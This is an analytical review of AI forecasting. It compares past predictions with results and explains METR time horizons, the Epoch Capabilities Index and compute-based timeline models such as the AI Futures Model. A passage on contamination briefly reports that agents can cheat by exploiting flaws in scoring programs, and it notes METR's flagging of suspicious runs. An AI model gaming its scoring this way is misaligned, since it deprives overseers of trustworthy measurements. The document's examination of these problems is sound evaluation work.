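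In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in the 2016 expert survey and judged the researchers' forecasts to have been about right rather than too slow. *Language models surprised us*, by contrast, collects impressions that AI has advanced faster than expected. One example is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had thought anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away but changed his view as systems improved.

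AI enthusiasts predicted 2025 test scores well but underestimated revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, mostly readers of a newsletter about AI, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, was 40%, and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual score of 82%) and too high for a programming test (88%, against 81%). They were furthest off on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual rate of $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

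### Who was closest in 2025 and 2026

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and so also had personal forecasts to check.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
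| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

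Todd's forecasts on the first two measures were already well above most of the panel's. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though not by much in Todd's estimate, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

The FrontierMath result is odd compared with Epoch AI's. Newsletter readers had correctly forecast a score of 40% for the end of 2025, while most LEAP participants, answering months later with more information, expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The readers were self-selected for their interest in AI, which was more useful on this question than a general record of good forecasting.

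Todd gives two reasons for predicting slower progress than occurred. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and it was unclear whether the faster rate would last, so Todd often chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd misjudged how scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so an equivalent rise from 10% would be to 20%, not 12%.

Todd's scoring is limited as evidence, partly because Todd had a stake in the result, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Most of the measures also rise as the best models become more capable, so a single wrong guess about that trend could produce most of the misses.

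### A Millennium problem, 28 years early

The largest known forecasting error concerns mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers' median prediction was that AI would solve an open problem of that kind in about 2054, as Todd reports. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

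Later forecasts were closer but still too slow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In June 2026, three months before the solution, the median forecast from the 17 people who had answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035. That question was stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, but slow publication would account for only a few years of the gap.

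The doubters reasonably argued that Olympiad problems are written for gifted school students to solve in an afternoon with known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Todd also thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries. In June 2025 the president of the Clay institute said AI was very far from making a serious contribution to the prize problems. The following month Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that it would soon do so, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

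AI took 14 months to cross this gap, counting from its olympiad gold in July 2025. The result was not a fluke, since AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem like Navier–Stokes, as an example of a problem that requires insight whose timing nobody can predict. They advised putting much wider margins on forecasts that depend on insight than on those that depend on steady work. The Navier–Stokes result supports that advice, though it came earlier than expected.

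The 2054 date is also hard to reconcile with another of the survey's forecasts, in which the same researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine could equal human mathematicians without solving the problems they had failed to solve. But respondents probably answered each question separately without comparing them, as they seem to have done with tasks and occupations.

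### How a fast scenario has fared

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. Many readers thought the story moved much too fast. In the summer of 2026 the group compared it with actual events and estimated that real progress had been roughly 70% to 90% as fast as in the story, a range that Todd also cites.

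The group's biggest error was about public attention, which had not grown at all by the group's chosen survey measure. The story had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which did not happen, and it assumed the leading US companies were more secure against theft and intrusion than they were. The group also concluded that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research at the story's starting point. The story underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic's annual rate was around $65 billion.

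The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the figure depends on which measures they include and how they average them. They also left out some predictions that had come due earlier. The comparison ends before the scenario's most important events, in which AI does the research itself, and the scenario could still be wrong about those after staying close to schedule for 16 months.

Forecasters did well when they expected little to change. Most thought AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, notes that it hasn't had one. The newsletter readers whose forecasts Epoch AI scored overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

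### Whether AGI forecasts are too late as well

If forecasters keep underrating AI on tests, their dates for AGI may be too late for the same reason. In a post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports that in the 2022 persuasion tournament, the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060 and the median expert in 2046. To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn a difficult video game quickly. These forecasters had underestimated progress on answering questions, so their dates for advanced AI were probably too late as well.

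The mathematics results strengthen the case, because a lack of original insight was a common reason for expecting AGI to take decades. Revenue also strengthens it, because revenue grows when customers find AI useful and can't be explained by companies training their models for a particular test.

People who expect AGI to arrive late don't necessarily expect low benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away, partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is, so a record score is little evidence against his view. Events in 2025 gave some support to his view of benchmarks. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts how models trained on mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, improved greatly at both but less at messier work.

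Direct tests have found little or no link between short-run accuracy and long-run views about AI. Among the people Epoch AI scored, those who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well on the year's questions as those who expected it sooner. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. Neither test is strong. Epoch AI's covered a single year and mostly people who expected human-level AI early. The tournament measured beliefs about catastrophe, not about when AGI would arrive, and its accuracy score included questions on hydrogen and nuclear weapons.

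Moving today's forecasts earlier because past ones were too late could also correct the same error twice. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In spring 2026, the answers of superforecasters on LEAP implied roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. The questions and many of the forecasters differ, but today's forecasts already account for much of the unexpectedly fast progress. They may not account for all of it, since the same panel's forecast for time horizons was nearly out of date within three weeks.

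When AI masters benchmarks earlier than expected, how far forecasters should move their dates for human-level AI depends on what they thought would happen after that. Someone in 2025 might have expected AI to master the hardest benchmarks in 2030 and to reach human level across all work in 2050. If AI masters the benchmarks in 2026, the first stage has taken one year instead of five. The new date for human-level AI is 2046 if the second stage still takes 20 years, or 2030 if it also goes five times as fast. The benchmark result doesn't show which is right, because it contains no information about the second stage. Forecasters should move their dates a lot if they expected AGI late because they thought AI would be slow to learn mathematics or programming, but only a little if their reasons were robots, reliability or the time employers take to reorganise.

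Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and no forecasts of AGI itself have resolved. The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1%, and the five experts in the field who answered put it at 9%.

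## Measured trends in what AI can do

Another way to forecast AI is to measure what it can do, plot the results over several years and extend the line. Most benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty for this. A test easy enough to measure a 2019 model is far too easy for a 2026 model. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index cover a wider range.

### How METR measures a time horizon

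Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact takes a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A computer scores every task.

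They then timed software, machine-learning and security professionals on the tasks. These professionals had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

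Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes people time t, and h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. How steeply success falls as tasks get longer depends on β. With natural logarithms, the 80% horizon is h × e^(−1.39/β).

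The measured horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. METR initially estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but 27 minutes at 80%, nearly 11 times shorter. For the models in the original paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple explanation for such gaps, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a task takes a human, like a radioactive atom's constant chance of decay. The chance of success on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is about a third of h. This model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but the real gap between its two horizons was much wider than predicted.

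Tasks that take people the same amount of time probably vary widely in difficulty for AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task. The two hours refer to how long the task takes people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster.

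### The trend from 2019 to 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the original tasks with a larger set of 228. The doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of that speed came from the change of tasks, since the doubling time for models released since 2024 had been 109 days on the old set.

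*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to February 2026. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the update's result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, citing the news site The Information.

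| Model | Released | Time horizon, at 50% success unless noted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | Lee |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes (revised estimate) | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Lee |
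| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week (presumably at 50%) | Faisal |

From GPT-2 to o1, the horizon doubled about ten times in 70 months, or once every 6.8 months. From o1 to GPT-6 Astra, it doubled about six times in 21 months, or once every 3.6 months, counting a working week as 40 hours. These are rough calculations from the end points, and METR changed its tasks during this period, but Faisal also reports a current doubling time of 3.6 months.

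At that speed the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January revision, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of compute they used for reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards correct solutions. That share cannot keep multiplying once it is large. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

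### Extending the line to eight hours

If the horizon doubles every D months, the time it takes to grow from one length to another is

months = D × log₂(target length / current length)

METR reported on May 8 that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success. Reaching eight hours would take another 1.37 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that would take 5.5 months from the announcement, until late October 2026. If it doubles every seven months, it would take 9.6 months, until late February 2027.

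When the LEAP panel answered the same question that spring, the median expert gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so eight hours was 2.4 doublings away. Taking until 2030 would mean a doubling time of roughly 20 months, almost three times the seven months METR had measured over the whole period since 2019. The panelists evidently either expected the trend to slow sharply or did not base their forecasts on it.

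AI has probably already reached an 80% horizon of eight hours. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, then its 80% horizon is between about seven and ten hours. AI would then have reached eight hours close to the date on the faster of the two schedules, and more than three years before the experts' median date. However, if the gap between Astra's two horizons is as wide as Claude Opus 4.5's, its 80% horizon would be less than four hours.

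### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses item-response theory, a set of statistical methods for estimating how able test-takers are and how hard the questions are at the same time, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain. In a common version of this method, the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

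score = σ(a × (C − D))

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but METR gets a task's difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from how well the models do.

The ECI can compare models that weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. If an old model and a middle one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the middle one and a new one on a hard benchmark, the middle model's scores link the other two. The series can therefore continue after the easy benchmark has stopped being useful. But an ECI point has no everyday meaning. The index can rank models fairly well, but ten points near the top represent as much progress as ten near the bottom only if the assumed curve is right.

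Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb for converting these rates into time horizons. Among the models METR tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon went with a gain of about five ECI points. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4, close to METR's own figures.

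This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Naam's rule comes from METR's models and both measures rely on tasks that a computer can score. A model that is unusually good at such tasks will do well on both.

People disagree more about whether progress has sped up again since late 2025. Anthropic's version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a steady pace with a single jump at Mythos, but argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors.

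### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care METR put into its tasks but rejects this assumption, which has many exceptions. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that in 2025 AI models completed some programming tasks that took people hours. Yet they failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people can often solve in a few minutes.

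The assumption holds fairly well within METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that task length accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of length, and found that it mostly does. The main exception is between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely more difficult for AI. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

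The best models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024. A small improvement in ability could add a lot to the horizon there, so METR's figures probably exaggerate progress in that period. This effect cannot explain the fast growth since o1, which was all above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

The human times are also uncertain. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on the two sets of longer tasks succeeded, and METR left the failures out of the average, so the estimated time for a hard task depends on the few people who completed it.

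Time horizons also depend on how well the people being timed know the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried their method on real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI's results matched the contractors' times. METR therefore advises readers to think of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. If the same ratio applied more widely, an eight-hour horizon would cover work that takes someone familiar with the project 27 to 96 minutes.

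### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal. Witkin notes that none involves working with other agents and very few penalize mistakes or require the AI to conserve a limited resource. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" found in real work. The average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have nine to 15.

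METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks but was improving on them about as fast as on tidy ones. This is the best reply to the objection that AI is only improving quickly on tidy tasks, though even the messier tasks in the study were fairly tidy. METR has since found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but the horizons themselves vary widely, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

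Naam makes the strongest version of this criticism, using data from inside AI companies. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend.

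Part of this gap is the difference between newcomers and insiders. If that accounts for a factor of five to 18, as it did with METR's software, a factor of about two to seven remains at OpenAI. Messy work is a plausible cause of the remainder. The slow growth is harder to interpret because OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rate would understate the improvement.

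For its November update, METR added tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had a similar result with its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models with the highest ECI scores did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

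### Few long tasks, saturation and contamination

METR has the least data on the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher quoted by Lee, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

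Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises the estimate for every model at once. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, AI would reach a given task length only 3.3 doublings later, a delay of 12 months at the recent pace or 23 at the older one. An error in the doubling time is more serious because its effect grows with the length of the forecast.

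Within 14 months of the original paper, METR's tasks were close to saturated, or too easy to tell the best models apart. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Harder tests take a lot of skilled labour to make. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so a 40-hour task needs about 160 hours of work, and 50 such tasks would need about 8,000 hours, more than three times what the original study used.

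METR keeps most of its tasks secret so that they don't leak into training data. But *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of many tasks are public, and that the original set had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could lengthen its model's horizon by training it on similar contests, without making it better at much else.

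This would distort the result for one model more easily than a trend across several companies and seven years. Agents can also cheat on a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs, which several people then check. For benchmarks in general, Sarma and colleagues recommend adding new questions every month, generating questions during the test, and strictly limiting access to others.

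### Why the trend does not give a date for AGI

Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025 that the 50% horizon would pass one month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. From 40 hours in September 2026, reaching 167 hours would take only about two more doublings, which would last until spring 2027 at the recent pace and late 2027 at the older one. Second Thoughts acknowledges that an AI that could do any month-long remote task could automate much of the economy. But the projection is for software tasks with clear goals, at a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept.

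No task length on METR's scale marks the arrival of AGI. Anyone who uses the trend to predict a date has to assume how long a horizon AGI requires and how fast AI is improving at everything METR doesn't measure. AI may improve at different speeds in different kinds of work. Second Thoughts compares this with manufacturing, where costs fall as production grows, but faster for solar panels than for wind turbines.

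Reinforcement learning drove much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics, but it is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. Some of what models learn from checkable problems, such as noticing their own mistakes, may still help with other work. Newsroom America reports that the central question now is how far progress carries over in this way.

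Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 40-hour horizon on checkable work and a 15-minute horizon on work that needs judgment. The 15-minute horizon must double 7.3 times to reach 40 hours, which takes about two and a half years if it doubles every four months and more than seven years if it doubles once a year. Under definitions of AGI that require nearly every task in nearly every occupation, the date depends on the kind of work at which AI improves more slowly.

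## Models that turn trends into dates

A trend gives a date only after someone decides how far it has to go. A forecasting model of AI therefore needs an input that grows, such as the compute used to train the best systems, and a threshold, which is the level of that input at which a stated capability should exist. The forecast is the date at which the input reaches the threshold. If the input grows by a factor of g each year,

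years to wait = log(threshold / current level) / log(g)

Researchers can often measure how fast the input grows, but they mostly have to guess the threshold because nobody has yet built the system.

### Biological anchors

The most influential early model came from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra treated compute as the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that this replaces a vague question with one about a measurable quantity.

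Cotra first used biological anchors to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. One anchor was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, and another was all the computation that went into evolution. Because these amounts differ enormously, Cotra spread the probability over several anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Cotra then projected when a developer could obtain enough compute, given falling hardware prices, rising budgets and more efficient algorithms.

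Suppose that each of those three trends multiplies the available compute by 1.5 a year, or by about 3.4 together. A threshold a million times today's level is then 11 years away. If the true threshold is a thousand times higher, the wait grows by less than six years. Fast growth therefore makes the model's dates fairly insensitive to errors in the threshold, but very sensitive to the growth rate.

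Cotra's best-guess model gave a 46% chance that the compute needed for transformative AI would be attainable by 2050, and Cotra's overall median for transformative AI was also 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. In August 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that later analyses with updated trends centre on about 2030. The estimates moved earlier because algorithms and compute improved faster than Cotra first assumed.

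The 2020 model left out AI's own contribution to AI research. Tom Davidson added it in a 2023 model. In his model, AI gradually replaces human researchers, which speeds up AI progress and makes AI better at replacing them. Davidson found that AI might go from slightly helping with research to doing all of it within a few years.

### A forecast from elapsed time alone

An outside-view prior is based only on how long people have tried to build AI that matches humans, not on how AI works. Under Laplace's rule, after n years of failure the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). AI research began in earnest in 1956, so after 70 years the rule gives a 1.4% chance for the next year and 12% for the next ten.

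In a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors", Davidson objected that the same rule would have given a 50% chance in the first year. Davidson preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, based on how often other ambitious research projects succeed. This makes the chance for the next ten years under 3%. Davidson also tried counting attempts by the amount of research and compute instead of by years, and settled on about 8% for AGI by 2036.

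A prior like this is a useful starting point for someone who has not yet looked at what AI can do. It shouldn't carry much weight afterwards, because it would be the same whether AI had made no progress over the past decade or had solved famous problems in mathematics.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published a more detailed model in December 2025. Its input is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. An algorithm that reaches the same ability with half the compute doubles effective compute.

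In the first stage, AI automates coding inside AI companies. This stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second stage, AI takes over what the team calls "research taste", the judgement needed to choose experiments and interpret their results. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. In the third stage, AI improves AI with little human help, first reaching Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and later superintelligence.

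How fast the third stage goes depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Let T be the time AI research takes to double its speed after full automation, and let each later doubling take b times as long as the one before. If b is less than 1, even an unlimited number of doublings fits into a finite time:

T + bT + b²T + … = T / (1 − b)

If the first doubling takes six months (T) and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before (b), an endless series of doublings would finish within 20 months. If b is 1.2, the fifth doubling alone takes more than a year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives 0.7 as the value implied by the older AI 2027 model and about 1.2 as the new median, counting only improvements in research judgement. In 38% of the new simulations, b was below 1. Real progress would eventually run into physical limits, and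 growing supplies of compute would speed it up even when b is above 1.

The team estimates b from how much more the best researchers get out of each experiment than average ones do (about four times as much), how quickly AI's judgement improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters and a former OpenAI researcher, trusts this part of the model less than the part that estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive.

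### Three ways to place the first threshold

The team originally defined the Automated Coder threshold by METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon is long enough. Kokotajlo estimated that the required horizon at 80% success was three years of human work, while Eli Lifland, another member of the team, estimated about 125 years. If the horizon keeps doubling every 5.5 months, this disagreement alone shifts the predicted date by two and a half years.

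The shape of the curve matters even more. Kokotajlo argues that the horizon should grow faster than exponentially, because AI starts a task with a head start over people but makes less progress per hour. The horizon is the point at which people catch up:

horizon = AI's head start / (human rate of progress − AI rate of progress)

If the head start is 12 units and the gap between the rates shrinks steadily from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1, the horizon grows from 3 to 4, 6 and then 12. The horizon becomes infinite when the gap reaches zero.

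In a discussion under the December post, a physicist replied to the AI Futures Project that an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming does only ten years of programming, so AI could be superhuman at a finite horizon. Kokotajlo agreed that someone could reasonably combine an exponential trend with a lower threshold, and said users can set the model that way. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, a plain exponential moved the model's date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if the horizon kept doubling every four months.

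Partly because of this, the AI Futures Project added two other methods in August 2026. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the team guesses how much a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company reserves for customers. The other method, which the team prefers, extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers.

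All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same few people chose the settings for each method and all three use the same compute projections. The team says it tried not to look at the results while choosing the settings but may have been subconsciously biased, and Lifland had seen the output of a simplified uplift model before setting the uplift figures.

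### Working through the uplift method

An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1. If it doubles every D months,

months = D × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20x. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The other rows below each change one of these estimates.

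| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 months | February 2030 |
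| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

The threshold affects the forecast date least. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the full model's median, delays the date by less than four months. This low sensitivity is the main advantage over forecasts based on time horizons, where the threshold was the least certain number.

Across the range of evidence the team considered, today's uplift affects the forecast most. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. A METR study of developers found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Lowering the estimate from 4x to 1.04x delays the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by more than two and a half years. The gap between the two figures is larger than it looks, because uplift minus 1 is 75 times as large at 4x as at 1.04x.

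The doubling time has a more direct effect, since the whole wait becomes twice as long if the doubling time does, and the evidence for it is weak. The team cites Anthropic surveys in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. That implies doubling about every two months, or every 3.5 after an adjustment for one unusually strong model. But the first figure was a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean from a different survey. If staff always exaggerate their gains by the same proportion, the estimate of today's uplift is too high but the doubling time is unaffected. If they exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive, the estimated doubling time is too short.

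The full model differs from this calculation near the threshold. In it, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%. AI therefore eventually does every task, and uplift grows faster than exponentially just before that point.

### A simpler model with fewer assumptions

The AI Futures Model has 33 adjustable parameters. One of them controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and changing it could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa wrote METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) partly for this reason. Kwa's model has eight parameters and uses neither time horizons nor research taste.

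Kwa assumes that people do only the research tasks AI can't do. If AI quickly does a fraction f of the tasks, the same staff finish the rest 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is twice as fast when f is 50% and 100 times as fast when f is 99%. The fraction rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. If a 20-fold increase in compute takes AI from 50% of tasks to 73%, which is within the range Kwa considers plausible, further 20-fold increases take it to 88%, 95%, 98% and just over 99%. At the growth rates Kwa used for early 2026, each increase takes about 14 months, so going from 50% to 99% takes a little more than five years even if AI does nothing to speed up the process.

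Kwa put the share at between 25% and 50% in January 2026. Including AI's own contribution and the uncertainty in the other numbers gives a median date of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research. Dates after 2036 required AI to automate tasks slowly and new ideas to become much harder to find. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

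That conclusion is stronger than the work behind it supports. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model, called its settings educated guesses and did not put much weight on the exact date. However, the result shows that an early date need not depend on the disputed shape of the time-horizon curve.

### Limits on chips, power and data

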